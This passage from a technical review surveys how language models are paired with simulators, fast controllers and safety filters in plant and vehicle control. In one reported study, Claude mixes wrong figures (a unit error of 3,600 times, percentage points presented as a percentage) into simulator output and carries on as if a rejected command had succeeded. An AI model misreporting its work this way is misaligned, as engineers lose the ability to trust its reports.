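The 2025 study's other experiment used a real plant with continuous temperatures, made up of two laboratory heaters on separate boards, with a fan constantly cooling one. The language model had to hold the heaters' average temperature at a set point by choosing each heater's power, between 0 and 0.3 W, for the next 30 seconds. One check tested whether the chosen powers would move the average closer to the set point, and another tested whether they were in range. When the model ran out of attempts, the software applied the best action it had, so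 this experiment did not test a fallback either.

The researchers compared the language models with PID control, the standard industrial method, which calculates each action from the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. They ran the comparison on the hardware and on a digital twin. Errors are in degrees.

| Plant | Controller | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
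|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | PID | 0.76 | 1.14 |
| Hardware | GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 1.26 |
| Digital twin | PID | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Digital twin | GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Digital twin | GPT-4o | 0.82 | 1.27 |
| Digital twin | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 2.12 | 2.45 |

The paper's abstract describes the language-model controller's performance as "similar" to PID's. This is reasonable for the root-mean-square error on hardware, which was 11 per cent higher than PID's. But the mean absolute error was 35 per cent higher on hardware and almost three times as high on the digital twin, where both controllers ran under the same conditions. The abstract also describes the role of the retries as critical, but the results table has no run without them.

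The temperature check rejected Llama 3's proposed actions only twice and GPT-4o's 32 times, yet Llama 3's error was more than twice as large. The check was lenient, since an action passes if it moves the average temperature a hundredth of a degree in the right direction. It also tests only the average, so it would accept one heater at 320 K and the other at 300 K as a perfect 310 K.

### Why the forecast should come from a simulator

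In this experiment, the digital twin took the place of the plant. According to the printed prompts, the language model itself had to calculate the temperatures 30 seconds ahead, and it did this badly. In one comparison, its error grew steadily from 0.1 K after 3 seconds to 3.3 K after 30 seconds, when it predicted 309.5 K and the correct solution of the heater's equation was 306.2 K.

Judging from the numbers in the prompts, the forecast probably leaves out heat losses. It rises in an almost straight line at 0.14 K per second. A heater of this size needs 2 J to warm by 1 K, so that rate corresponds to about 0.28 W of heating with no losses. At this temperature, however, convection and radiation remove about 0.23 W. The remaining 0.05 W or so warms the heater by only about 0.02 K per second, which matches the correct solution. One of the calculations printed in the paper also leaves out heat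 losses. Another gives 2 × 12.46 as 20.9 and then subtracts a heat loss in watts from an energy in joules.

A check based on such a forecast would approve an action because it was predicted to reach 309.5 K, when the heater would still be more than 3 degrees below that temperature. Newer language models make fewer such errors, but a few lines of code can solve the equation exactly and almost instantly, so there is little reason to use a language model for the forecast.

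The loop was also slower on the hardware, where a decision took 34 seconds on average, longer than the 30 seconds it was meant to cover. On the digital twin, the average was 12 seconds. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the plant changing during retries. Each retry used fresh sensor readings, but the heaters had kept running on the old command, so the readings no longer matched the state that the earlier proposal had assumed. This mismatch caused more retries, during which the temperatures moved further. GPT-3.5 needed 59 retries on the hardware and 19 on the digital twin, which the researchers paused while the language model worked.

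### Diagrams, judges and simulators as checks

Proposals can also be checked without a simulation, usually with less effort. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) describes a system in which the language model can only observe and propose. Software checks each proposal against the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, the engineering drawing that shows how the plant's equipment, sensors and valves are connected. It treats the diagram as a graph and checks that the named device exists, that software can actuate it, and that the action is consistent with the position the device takes when it fails. It also checks what lies downstream and applies a list of forbidden actions for each scenario.

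Schall wrote 43 faulty proposals to test these checks, which caught all of them. In another 50 runs with language models, between 10 and 70 per cent produced an unsafe proposal, and the checks again missed none. These results apply only to the types of error that the checks cover, in five synthetic scenarios. They also do not measure how often the checks reject sound proposals, so a checker that rejected everything would score just as well.

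A diagram also doesn't show speeds or quantities. The proposal to cap the coolant valve at 60 per cent names a real valve that software can move, so it would pass a diagram check unless someone had listed it as forbidden. Only a calculation of heat released and heat removed shows that the reactor will overheat. A diagram check is still worth running first, because it is quick and catches errors that would waste a simulation, such as a command to a pump that doesn't exist.

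*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared several kinds of check by their effect on a simulated plant. The plant converts isopropanol to acetone and purifies it by distillation, and it has 11 independent protective functions that the language model could not bypass. Each of the 20 test scenarios contained one, two or three faults, such as a failed pump. The language model acted as an operator would, for example by starting a standby pump. With no intervention, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios, at an assumed cost of $399,000.

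One version of the system checked only that a command could be executed. Others added a second language model as judge, a digital twin, or fixed rules about evidence, authority, procedures and limits, sometimes with a projection of the consequences. With such checks, three of the four language models (GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B) reduced stops to between 5 and 8 and recovered $209,000 to $265,000.

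The checks made the clearest difference for Llama 3.2, the smallest model, which had 13 stops without checks, 7 with fixed rules and 15 with a language model as judge. The difference between 13 and 15 may be chance, but the judge did not reduce the number of stops. An action that looks sensible in text can still push the plant towards a shutdown, and a second language model reading the same text may also rate it as sensible.

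In four scenarios, the condenser lost cooling, and none of the single actions that the researchers tried could prevent the plant from stopping. Five stops is therefore close to the best result that single actions could achieve. The digital twin used the same model as the simulated plant, so its predictions had no modelling error, and a simulator of a real plant would do worse.

### Letting the language model run the simulator

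In the examples so far, other software ran the simulation and returned the result. In *Large Language Model Agent for User-Friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, Liang, Groll and Sin (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 direct access to AVEVA Process Simulation, a commercial program for designing chemical plants. Claude could read and set variables, add equipment and check whether the simulation had reached a solution. They tested this on a distillation column that separates methanol from water.

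The researchers asked Claude to produce methanol of more than 95 per cent purity by changing the reflux ratio, which determines how much of the condensed product flows back into the column. Claude started from a ratio of 1.0, and the simulator calculated a purity of 84.2 per cent. It then tried 1.5, which gave 96.3 per cent in the simulator. To save energy, it lowered the ratio and simulated 1.2 (91.5 per cent), 1.4 (93.9) and 1.45 (95.1). The chosen setting needed 6 per cent more heating and cooling than the original.

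The errors were in what Claude added to the simulator's results. It reported a 10.9 per cent gain in purity, but the gain was 10.9 percentage points, a relative increase of 12.9 per cent. It also gave the column's energy use as 20.6 MJ per hour, when the heating and cooling figures add up to 20.6 MJ per second, 3,600 times as much. The paper does not mention this error. Claude predicted, without simulating it, that using the hot bottom product to warm the feed would save 15 to 25 per cent of the energy. Liang and colleagues consider 2 to 5 per cent more realistic. A reader could easily mistake all of these numbers for simulation results, because they appeared in the same answers as the simulator's output.

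A different failure occurred when Claude built a simulation of the column from scratch. It tried to set the flow of methanol product to 5 kg/s, but the program calculates that flow from other settings, and users cannot set it directly. Claude carried on as if the command had worked. The simulation solved without an error, and the product flow in the final result was 5.68 kg/s. The target was also poor, since the feed contained about 6.4 kg/s of methanol.

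In a propose-and-simulate loop, this failure would mean the simulator had tested a different action from the one proposed. The remedy is to read every setting back after writing it and reject the run if any value differs. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes a similar system, which makes each change on a temporary copy of the model, reads back key properties, and keeps the change only if they are right.

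Liang and colleagues left one step to a person, switching from approximate to rigorous calculation, because the switch often stops the simulation from converging. Claude summarized the column's performance before that switch, when the values were still approximate. Software that runs the loop should therefore also check whether a result came from approximate or rigorous calculation before counting it as a pass.

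### Designing a controller in simulation before operation

A simulator can also help before the plant starts running, when there is time for hundreds of trials and an engineer can review the outcome. In *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning*, Luna Rueda, Hellgardt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write a complete control design for a gas preheater from its equations. The preheater is a heated tank in which outlet flow mainly affects pressure and heat input mainly affects temperature.

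GPT-5.4 wrote the code in stages. It chose which actuator should control which quantity, and wrote the controller, the test scenario and the program that tunes the controller. After each stage, software checked that the code had valid syntax, could be loaded and contained the required functions. If a check failed, GPT-5.4 received the error and tried again. The finished design sensibly paired pressure with outlet flow and temperature with heat, and all the code ran without manual changes.

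The tuning program simulated 55 versions of the controller and reduced the score it was minimizing by 26.5 per cent, measured against the language model's first settings rather than an engineer's design. Mean error fell by 33 per cent for pressure and about 6 per cent for temperature, while the largest error hardly changed.

The reason is how the score was calculated. It multiplies the mean error by the largest error, which is meant to prevent large excursions. But the test scenario shifts each set point by 0.1 on a normalized scale, so at that instant the error is 0.1 whatever the controller does. The largest error was 0.1003 before tuning and 0.1001 after. GPT-5.4's code passed every check, but a disturbance could still push the pressure almost 0.1 off target without affecting the largest-error term. Scoring set-point changes and disturbances separately would fix this.

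Luna Rueda and colleagues acknowledge that their checks confirm only that the pieces of code fit together, and that they tried one process, one language model and one run. They also used the same scenario for tuning and evaluation. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) cites work in which stronger checks, combining a syntax checker, a compiler and a model checker, raised the success rate of generated code for industrial controllers from 47 to 72 per cent.

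A controller tuned in one simulator can perform much worse on a plant that differs from it. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a line that pulls a continuous sheet through rollers at controlled tension. The researchers deliberately set wrong parameters in the simulator used to design the controller, including friction a third too low and disturbances a fifth of their true size. The "real" line was another simulation, although the paper's abstract mentions a lab-scale system.

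The language model compared three kinds of controller in the design simulator and chose LQR, which multiplies the measured errors by fixed gains calculated in advance. In that simulator, the LQR controller's typical tension error was 0.38 newtons, against 0.58 for MPC. On the "real" line, the LQR controller's error was 2.36 newtons, about six times its error in the design simulator, while the MPC baseline's was 1.62. The design simulator had underestimated the errors and ranked the two controllers in the wrong order. After two rounds of adjustment using data from the "real" line, the LQR controller's error fell to 1.04 newtons.

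### What a pass leaves open

A pass means that one proposal, from one starting state, broke none of the listed rules in one model of the plant. The most obvious weakness of the test is that the model may be wrong. Suppose the example heater must stay below 20 degrees above ambient, and the language model proposes a fixed power of 3.9. If the simulated heater keeps 90 per cent of its excess temperature at each step, it settles at 19.5 degrees above ambient and the proposal passes. If the real heater keeps 91 per cent, it settles at 21.7, which is over the limit.

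Engineers can allow for such errors by keeping a record of past predictions and what the plant then did. If the simulator has been wrong by up to 2.5 degrees, the software should reject any proposal with a predicted peak above 17.5 degrees. However, a new proposal often takes the plant into conditions outside that record, so the margin should be wider for proposals far from normal operation.

Tests can also miss failures caused by disturbances, especially when they apply them one at a time, as the preheater's scenario does. Suppose the reactor's coolant valve can open to at most 70 per cent. If the reaction releases 6.8 kW instead of 6.5 kW, the valve has to open to 68 per cent. If warmer cooling water reduces the heat removed for each per cent of opening from 0.1 to 0.095 kW, the valve has to open to 68.4 per cent. Both are within the cap, but if the two disturbances happen at once, the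 valve would have to open to 71.6 per cent, so the reactor overheats. OperAItor's scenarios with two and three faults are useful for this reason.

A simulator that uses the same model as the controller repeats that model's errors, including any about the sensors. The preheater's controller uses feedforward, so it changes the outlet flow as soon as a meter registers a change at the inlet. In the simulation, this correction works almost perfectly because the controller receives the exact inlet flow. On a real plant, the inlet flow might rise by 100 kg/s while the meter registers a rise of only 95 kg/s. A tank holding 500 kg would then gain 1 per cent of its contents every second until the feedback loop corrected the outlet flow. The risk grows when one language model writes both the controller and its test, because the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Engineers can reduce the risk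 by fitting the simulator to plant data that was not used to design the controller, and by adding errors to the simulated sensors.

Each retry is another chance for a bad proposal to pass the check. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad proposals. This may be tolerable if a good action exists and the language model usually finds it. But in the four condenser scenarios, none of the single actions tried could save the plant, so passing any of them would be a mistake. The chance of a mistaken pass rises from 5 per cent with one attempt to 26 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶) with six independent attempts.

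Feedback can make this worse by leading the language model towards actions whose faults the checker misses. Suppose a heater's temperature starts at 15 and must not exceed 20, and the simulator runs for only ten steps. A fixed power of 5 raises the temperature to 21.5, so the checker rejects the proposal and reports the excess. The language model then tries powers of 4.8 (reaching 20.9), 4.6 (20.2) and finally 4.5 (19.9), which passes. At that power, the temperature exceeds 20 one step after the simulation ends and eventually settles at 22.5, even though the simulator's equations are correct and the language model followed the feedback.

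Running the simulation until the temperature settles would close this gap. To guard against gaps that nobody has noticed, designers can hold back some tests. The language model receives feedback from the ordinary scenarios, but a proposal that passes them must also pass a final set of tests with different disturbances and longer runs, and the software never reports those results to the language model. If the proposal fails the final set, the loop ends and the fallback takes over, because retrying until a proposal passed would turn the held-back tests into ordinary ones.

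## Running a slow language model above a fast controller

A proposal that passes simulation can still reach the plant too late, because the plant's state keeps changing while the language model writes its reply. Most designs therefore run the controller at a fixed rate, separately from the language model. The controller keeps the last accepted parameter update until the language model finishes another, which engineers call a zero-order hold.

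Reusing old settings is much safer than repeating old actions. A controller with a ten-second-old speed limit still steers and brakes using current measurements, while a car repeating an old steering command can't respond to anything that has happened since. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, measured how much repeating commands worsens driving in a simulator, without MPC. They attached a small, fast network to a language model. The network uses the current camera image and the language model's stored interpretation of the scene to issue driving commands.

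When the network issued a new command every 100 milliseconds and repeated it once in between, the car completed 82.1 per cent of its routes on average and left the route 11.3 times per kilometre. With a new command every 50 milliseconds, it completed 94.0 per cent and left the route 4.3 times per kilometre. The driving was still far from safe, with 11.2 vehicle collisions per kilometre.

### How far the plant moves during a reply

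Baumann and colleagues timed 60 replies from a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B. Replies took an average of 5.52 seconds on the scale-model car's own computer and 0.91 seconds on a desktop graphics card. The car normally drives at 5 to 7 m/s. At 7 m/s, it travels about 39 metres during a reply from its own computer and about 6 metres during one from the desktop card. On the two-heater bench, where the controller acts every 5 seconds, a 5.5-second reply takes about one control step.

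The settings can also be based on data older than the reply time. The language model receives its data before it starts writing, so the data is already 5.5 seconds old when an update arrives. If the next reply starts immediately, the update stays in force for another 5.5 seconds. By then the data is 11 seconds old, and the car has travelled 77 metres since it was collected. A full correction on this car takes longer still, because one module has to evaluate the driving before another changes the settings.

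Reply time depends on the length of the reply as well as the size of the model. It is roughly the number of tokens (word fragments) in the reply divided by the number the model generates per second. For Qwen on the car, 121 tokens at 22 per second take 5.5 seconds. *RobotxR1* (2025) describes a successor with a model less than half that size. The smaller model generated about 39 tokens per second, but its average reply took 8.3 seconds, which implies more than 300 tokens.

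Shrinking a model can make its replies take longer. In *Before Parc Fermé* (2026), Benfenati, Azimi and colleagues removed 20 per cent of the parameters from the module that writes this car's settings. The module then wrote 51 tokens per second instead of 45, but its reply time doubled from about 4.1 to 8.2 seconds because the replies became longer. They suggest asking the module to write only the settings that need to change.

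Some newer systems reply much faster, usually on more powerful hardware. *Agentic Driving Coach* (Prahlad, Fan and Kim, 2026) limited replies to 30 tokens and recorded the slowest of 300 calls to each of several models on a workstation. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a language-based driving planner that produces 10 plans a second with written reasoning and 20 without. Other systems still take seconds. In *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), a language model adjusts how roadside computers schedule computing tasks for vehicles. The 27 calls to the model averaged 3.0 seconds, and the slowest 5 per cent took more than 4.3 seconds.

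| Model and hardware | Source | Reply time | Distance at 7 m/s | Control steps of 0.05 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, uncompressed, car's computer | Baumann and colleagues | 30.5 s | 213 m | 610 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, compressed, car's computer | Baumann and colleagues | 5.5 s | 39 m | 110 |
| Live calls for task scheduling | *When Do LLM Agents Help?* | 3.0 s | 21 m | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, compressed, desktop card | Baumann and colleagues | 0.91 s | 6.4 m | 18 |
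| Llama 3 70B, workstation, slowest call | Prahlad and colleagues | 0.61 s | 4.3 m | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B, workstation, slowest call | Prahlad and colleagues | 0.25 s | 1.8 m | 5 |
| Driving planner with reasoning, workstation card | *RAD-LAD* | 0.1 s | 0.7 m | 2 |

### The language model as an unreliable network

Control engineers have long used mathematical methods to handle sensors and controllers that communicate over imperfect networks. Du and Chan argue that the same methods apply to a language model, because its faults resemble those of a network.

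| Language model | Network equivalent | Example | Existing analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | Delay | A lane choice based on traffic 5.5 seconds ago | Proofs of stability up to a stated delay |
| Failed or timed-out call | Dropout (a lost message) | The connection fails and no new settings arrive | Models of how often messages are lost |
| Output limited to certain values | Quantization (rounding to fixed steps) | A weight can be 3 or 4 but not 3.5 | Limits on the effect of rounding |
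| Plausible but wrong output | Disturbance | A limit of 10 m/s when the passenger asked for 10 km/h | Limits on the response to a disturbance |

The software can detect a dropout and keep the old settings. In tests for *RobotxR1*, for example, an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote unusable settings three times, apparently in 20 runs. A wrong reply in the right format is harder to detect, so Du and Chan treat it as a disturbance that reaches the controller.

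The borrowed methods also bring assumptions that may not hold. The simplest dropout model assumes that calls fail independently, so if 10 per cent of calls fail, the chance that three given calls in a row all fail is 1 in 1,000. But when a car enters a tunnel, every call to a cloud model may fail until the car comes out, so the analysis needs a dropout model in which one failure makes the next more likely. Proofs about delay need a maximum delay, not just an average. The software can impose one by discarding any reply that takes longer than, say, 6 seconds and treating it as a dropout.

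### A template for stability

Du and Chan's template for proving stability relies on a property called input-to-state stability. A system has this property if the effect of its starting point fades and the size of the disturbance limits any lasting deviation. The example heater, which follows x(next) = 0.9x + 0.5u, has this property. If its power differs from the intended value by at most e at every step, then after t steps its temperature differs from the intended one by at most

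0.9ᵗ × (starting difference) + 5e.

The first term shrinks by a tenth at each step. The second persists because each step adds up to 0.5e of error and retains nine-tenths of the accumulated error, so it is at most 0.5e / 0.1 = 5e. A power error of 0.2 can therefore shift the temperature by at most 1 degree in the long run.

The template treats the language model's settings as the ideal settings plus an error. It assumes that an error in the settings changes the controller's action by at most a fixed multiple of that error, and treats this change as a disturbance. If the loop with ideal settings is input-to-state stable and the probability of large errors has a known limit, the plant stays within some distance of its target, and that distance grows with the errors and with the time between the language model's replies.

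This is a template rather than a theorem because designers have to prove these assumptions for each design, and no one has yet proved a general limit on the language model's errors. A range check limits the size of those errors, but often too loosely to be useful. If the language model can set the heater's power anywhere from 0 to 5, the error is at most 5, so the formula allows a lasting deviation of 25 degrees, which is the heater's entire range.

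Knowing the error rate would not be enough either. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains an error too large for the controller to tolerate. A car that receives a reply every 5.5 seconds gets about 650 an hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error in an hour is about 48 per cent.

Hard limits can also break the assumption that small errors have small effects. The car from the earlier example, travelling at 7 m/s, can slow only to 6.8 m/s in one control step. If the language model sets a hard limit of 6.80 m/s, the controller brakes fully, but at 6.79 m/s the controller's optimization problem has no solution.

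The template also starts from a loop that is already stable with ideal settings, but each update can change those settings. Even if the loop is stable under each setting, switching between settings can make it unstable.

### How two stable tunings can become unstable

Suppose a plant has two control errors, a and b, and the language model can choose between two tunings of its controller:

- **Tuning 1:** a(next) = 0.5a + 2b and b(next) = 0.5b
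- **Tuning 2:** a(next) = 0.5a and b(next) = 2a + 0.5b

In matrix form, the two tunings are A1 = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and A2 = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]. Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5, so either tuning on its own eventually removes both errors, but one error can rise first. From a = 0 and b = 1, tuning 1 halves b at every step, while a rises to 2, stays there for one more step, then falls to 1.5, 1 and 0.63 and continues toward zero.

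If the language model alternates between the tunings at every step, each tuning amplifies the error that the other just increased. From the same starting point, b reaches 4.25 after two steps, 19.1 after four and 85.5 after six. Every two steps multiply the errors by the matrix A2A1 = [[0.25, 1], [1, 4.25]]. Its largest eigenvalue is 4.49, so the errors grow about 4.5-fold every two steps.

Holding each tuning for five steps restores stability, and the errors shrink to about 39 per cent of their size every ten steps. With four-step holds, the errors still grow by about 0.8 per cent every eight steps. If every hold lasts at least five steps, the combined error √(a² + b²) falls by at least 37 per cent during each hold, so any such pattern of switching is stable.

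Control engineers call this minimum holding time a dwell time. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), a long enough dwell time can always stabilize switching between stable models of the kind it considers. *Fast Feedback Control over Multi-hop Wireless Networks* (2019) describes a looser rule that sets a minimum for the average time between switches, so a system can occasionally switch sooner.

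A slow language model reduces this risk. With control steps of 0.05 seconds, a 5.5-second reply leaves 110 steps between updates, far more than the five needed here. A model that replies in 0.1 seconds could change the tuning every two steps, so the rule matters more as language models get faster. The rule also matters when the controller is slow. If the two-heater bench needed five steps between changes, or 25 seconds, a model replying every 5.5 seconds could easily change the tuning too soon.

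### Deciding when to switch

The software should enforce the holding time, since the language model may send a new update at any moment. If several updates arrive during a hold, the software can keep the newest and check it again when the hold ends. An emergency fallback should take effect immediately, but the system can wait for the holding time to pass before returning to normal settings.

Better controller design can shorten the holding time. *Variable-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Switched Systems* (2026) presents a method that, in the paper's examples, needs only two steps per mode, however many modes there are.

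Another approach is to let the plant's state determine when an update is safe. Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, accept a new controller only if

(plant gain) × (controller gain + 1) × (distance from target) ≤ budget.

A gain is a limit on how much a component can amplify its input. With a plant gain of 2 and a budget of 1, a controller with a gain of 4 can take over only within 0.1 of the target, while one with a gain of 1 can take over within 0.25. Beyond that distance, the old controller stays in place. The proof covers neural-network controllers on a plant that is already stable, and it requires the budgets to shrink over successive updates when disturbances die out. Applying the rule to MPC would need a separate proof.

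In *Novel Multi-objective Switched Model Predictive Control with Feasibility and Stability Guarantees*, Niepötter, Grimm and Cunis (2025) show that switching between model predictive controllers can break recursive feasibility. Each controller's guarantee depends on the plant moving as that controller planned, but the plant may move differently while another controller is in charge. They solve this by running all the controllers in parallel and making each plan satisfy the other controllers' limits as well.

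To keep the system stable, Niepötter and colleagues also let a controller return only if its planned cost is lower than when it last took over. In the example with two tunings, this rule would prevent the return to tuning 1 after two steps, because the errors have grown more than fourfold. The method suits a fixed set of modes, because if the language model writes new weights each time, there is no earlier cost to compare with. The basic version also assumes no disturbances, though the researchers offer another that allows for them.

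Calling the language model less often reduces switching and chances for error. Du and Chan describe a rule that triggers a new call when the state has changed since the last call by more than a set fraction of its current value. If the last call was at a temperature of 20 and the fraction is a tenth, the next call comes when the temperature falls to about 18.2 or rises to about 22.2.

### Expiry dates and fresh checks

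Even if the software accepts updates at safe intervals, an update may be out of date by the time it arrives. Suppose the nearest vehicle in the left lane is 30 metres behind when the language model is queried, and 5.5 seconds later the model outputs an instruction to move left based on that gap. If that vehicle is 5 m/s faster than the car, the gap has shrunk to 2.5 metres by then.

The language model's requests to the controller need expiry times that depend on their content. A preference for gentle driving can last the whole journey, but a decision about a gap in traffic may be out of date in less than a second. The software should measure a request's age from the time of the sensor data behind it. If it measures from when the reply arrives, a slow reply will look new.

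Some robots discard only the part of a reply that has expired. The laboratory robot in *Long-Term Memory for VLA-based Agents in Open-World Task Execution* (2026) continues its old plan while a model computes a new one, because a sudden pause could spill chemicals. The model plans from where it predicts the robot will be when the new plan arrives, and the software then removes the actions whose time has passed. *HIPC* (2026) uses a similar prediction for a humanoid robot, with a planner running twice a second above a controller running 50 times a second. Prediction is less reliable over longer delays. If the car's predicted speed is wrong by 1 m/s, its predicted position is 5.5 metres off by the end of a 5.5-second reply.

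When a reply arrives, the software should use current measurements to repeat the feasibility test and any simulation. It should also check whether the settings have changed since the language model read them. If an operator has lowered a heater's cap in the meantime, a reply based on the old settings could raise it again.

Prahlad and colleagues tested strict deadlines with a simulated driving coach. Every 100 milliseconds, the software prompted a language model to choose between doing nothing, warning the driver and operating the car. If the reply was late, fixed code triggered a fallback such as emergency braking. The researchers set each deadline to the slowest of 300 timed calls, but that time was not a guaranteed maximum, and some later replies exceeded it. They attribute the late replies partly to interference from other software and to the frequency of the calls.

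The smallest model replied within 186 milliseconds in the timing tests, but the car failed to stop at a stop sign. The prompt for that test already contained the speed and distance thresholds for each response, so a few lines of ordinary code could have made the decision almost instantly.

### Local models, cloud models and lost connections

Baumann and colleagues prefer to run the language model on the car because a cloud model adds concerns about delay, connection failures, security and privacy. On their car, the slow language model runs on the graphics processor and the fast controller on the main processor. But a model that runs on the car has to be small and compressed. Compression cut Qwen's reply time on the car from 30.5 to 5.5 seconds and barely changed its accuracy in judging the driving. The average improvement in control fell from 52 to 47 per cent, though, and when told to reduce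 jerkiness, the compressed model did 3 per cent worse than the default settings. The simulated results vary between runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Du and Chan report that researchers increasingly run demanding reasoning in the cloud and make urgent decisions on the machine. In a car, a cloud model could interpret a passenger's preferences while a local system handles anything that depends on current traffic. On the heater bench, a few seconds of delay would matter little, so the choice between cloud and local computing depends more on privacy and the reliability of the connection.

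According to *When Do LLM Agents Help?*, the software can keep the last settings or return to a default if the connection to the language model fails. Keeping the last settings avoids a sudden change, but it also keeps any mistake in them, and the language model can't correct that mistake during the outage. One such mistake was the minimum speed that left the scale-model car with no permitted plan for stopping.

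A better rule is to keep the last settings for a limited time and then switch to defaults that engineers have tested for operation without the language model. The switch needs a feasibility check and perhaps a transition, since the defaults may not suit the plant's current state. When the connection returns, the software should discard requests that expired during the outage and send the language model fresh measurements before accepting a new update.

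## Building a safety layer the language model cannot alter

A parameter update that arrives on time and passes its simulation can still lead to a dangerous command an hour later, when a sensor drifts or another vehicle cuts in. A safety layer guards against this by checking commands instead of updates. It is usually a safety filter that sits between the controller and the actuators and keeps the plant within a set of safe states. Engineers choose that set, and the language model must not be able to edit it.

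| Layer | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Limits how fast the plant may approach the edge of the safe set | Accurate measurements, frequent checks, strong enough actuators |
| Terminal safe set | Makes every plan end where the plant can stay safe indefinitely | A correct set, and a solver that respects it |
| Backup controller with a monitor | Takes over while a safe stop is still possible | A backup that works from every state where it may take over |
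| Process trip | Shuts equipment down at a fixed threshold | A sensor, logic and valve that control failures cannot disable |

### Slowing down before the edge

A control barrier function, written h, measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The filter enforces the condition

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h,

where α is a positive number that engineers choose. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly near the edge, and not at all once it reaches zero. As Du and Chan explain, the filter picks the command closest to the requested one that meets this condition, so it leaves safe commands alone.

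Suppose a car must stay at least 10 m from a stationary obstacle, and the current gap is g. The margin is h = g − 10, and driving towards the obstacle at speed v shrinks it by v metres every second. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

v ≤ 0.5(g − 10).

If the language model outputs a target speed of 15 m/s, the filter leaves it unchanged when the gap is 40 m or more. The filter lowers it to 10 m/s at 30 m and to 1 m/s at 12 m. A car driving exactly at the limit loses about 39 per cent of its remaining margin each second, so it approaches a 10 m gap without crossing below it.

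This works only if the car can slow down as fast as the limit falls. At 15 m/s and a gap of 40 m, it would have to brake at 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 m/s², but the car in the earlier examples can brake at only 4 m/s². Engineers can choose a smaller α or subtract the braking distance from the margin. *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (Dokania and Nakka, 2026) subtracts v²/(2a), where a is the maximum deceleration. For this car, that distance is 28 m at 15 m/s, so it may hold that speed only while the gap is above about 38 m.

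The filter also has to run often. If the car is 30 m away and holds the permitted 10 m/s for two seconds without another check, it uses up the whole margin. The speed v is the rate at which the gap closes, so it includes the obstacle's movement. If a vehicle 12 m away approaches at 3 m/s, the condition requires the car to reverse at 2 m/s.

### Making every plan end somewhere safe

A barrier filter corrects one command at a time, so a robot can start along a path that it later has to abandon. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, put the safety condition inside the controller instead. They use a safety value function, which gives the smallest margin a robot would have from an obstacle if it took the best actions from its current state. The controller may choose only plans that end in a state where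 this value is zero or more, because from there the robot can avoid the obstacle indefinitely.

The researchers prove recursive feasibility for a robot that starts in a safe state. The proof assumes an exact value function and a model without disturbances. Computing the value function exactly is usually practical only for systems with fewer than six state variables. Their robot arm has 14, so they trained a neural network to approximate the function. They acknowledge that the learned version has no formal guarantee.

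In simulation, the arm started from 100 random states at each of five horizons. The new method avoided the obstacle in 80 to 88 per cent of runs, depending on the horizon. Plain MPC avoided it in 53 per cent of runs at the shortest horizon and 84 per cent at the longest. A filter that used the same value function to correct plain MPC's commands did about as well as the new method, at 80 to 90 per cent. On the real arm, with a virtual obstacle, the new method was safe in 8 of 10 trials, the filter in 4 and plain MPC in 3.

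The new method failed in 83 simulated runs. In 72 of them, the solver stopped satisfying the terminal condition before the collision, although the arm was still inside the learned safe set. According to the learned function, a safe plan still existed, but the solver did not find it. A larger safety buffer can make this worse by making the solver's problem harder.

A terminal condition improves the controller but doesn't check it independently, since the same solver handles the safety condition and any weights that the language model has changed. The terminal set also applies only to the task it was trained for. Wang and colleagues trained theirs for a 6.8 kg load, and it still worked with 7.5 kg on the real arm. If a user asked a robot to lift something much heavier, the set could be wrong without triggering an error message. Software should record the range of loads for which each set is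 valid and refuse requests outside it.

### Why penalties are not enough

Some controllers have no solver that can enforce a hard limit. For instance, the car that responds to passengers' comments takes a cost-weighted average of sampled plans and only penalizes collisions. In *Exact-Safe MPPI*, Coker and Cui (2026) point out that neither such penalties nor taking more samples from safe regions guarantees safety.

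Averaging good plans can produce a bad one. If one plan passes an obstacle 2 m to the left and an equally good one passes 2 m to the right, their average hits the obstacle. The weights also depend only on differences in cost. If every sampled plan ends in a collision and incurs a penalty of 1,000, the penalties cancel out, and the controller carries out an average of colliding plans.

Coker and Cui's method, published in October 2026, applies a barrier filter to the final command and to every sampled plan. The filter on the final command protects the vehicle. Filtering the sampled plans as well lets the planner predict the motion that will result, so it is less likely to choose plans that the filter keeps overriding.

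The method also changes how the filter handles several obstacles. An earlier method merged all the margins into one smooth function, which always understates the smallest margin. In the middle of one gap between two obstacles, the true barrier value was 0.606, but smoothing lowered it by 0.693, to below zero, so the filter treated the open gap as closed. In 1,050 simulated runs with gaps that smoothing had closed, no vehicle got through, and almost all became stuck. The new method uses the exact smallest margin and enforces the condition for every obstacle whose margin is close to it. It got the vehicle through that gap, and none of the 4,950 runs in the experiment violated a safety limit.

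The proof applies to a filter that acts continuously and always has a solution. Coker and Cui acknowledge that the proof doesn't directly cover a computer that acts in steps, although their simulated vehicle stayed in the safe set with steps of 2 milliseconds.

### When the safety limit can give way

Sometimes no command meets the filter's condition. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves a gap of 8 m, the condition in the example requires the car to back away at 1 m/s, which a car moving forwards cannot do at once. Designers often avoid this by adding a slack variable, which turns the barrier condition into a soft limit.

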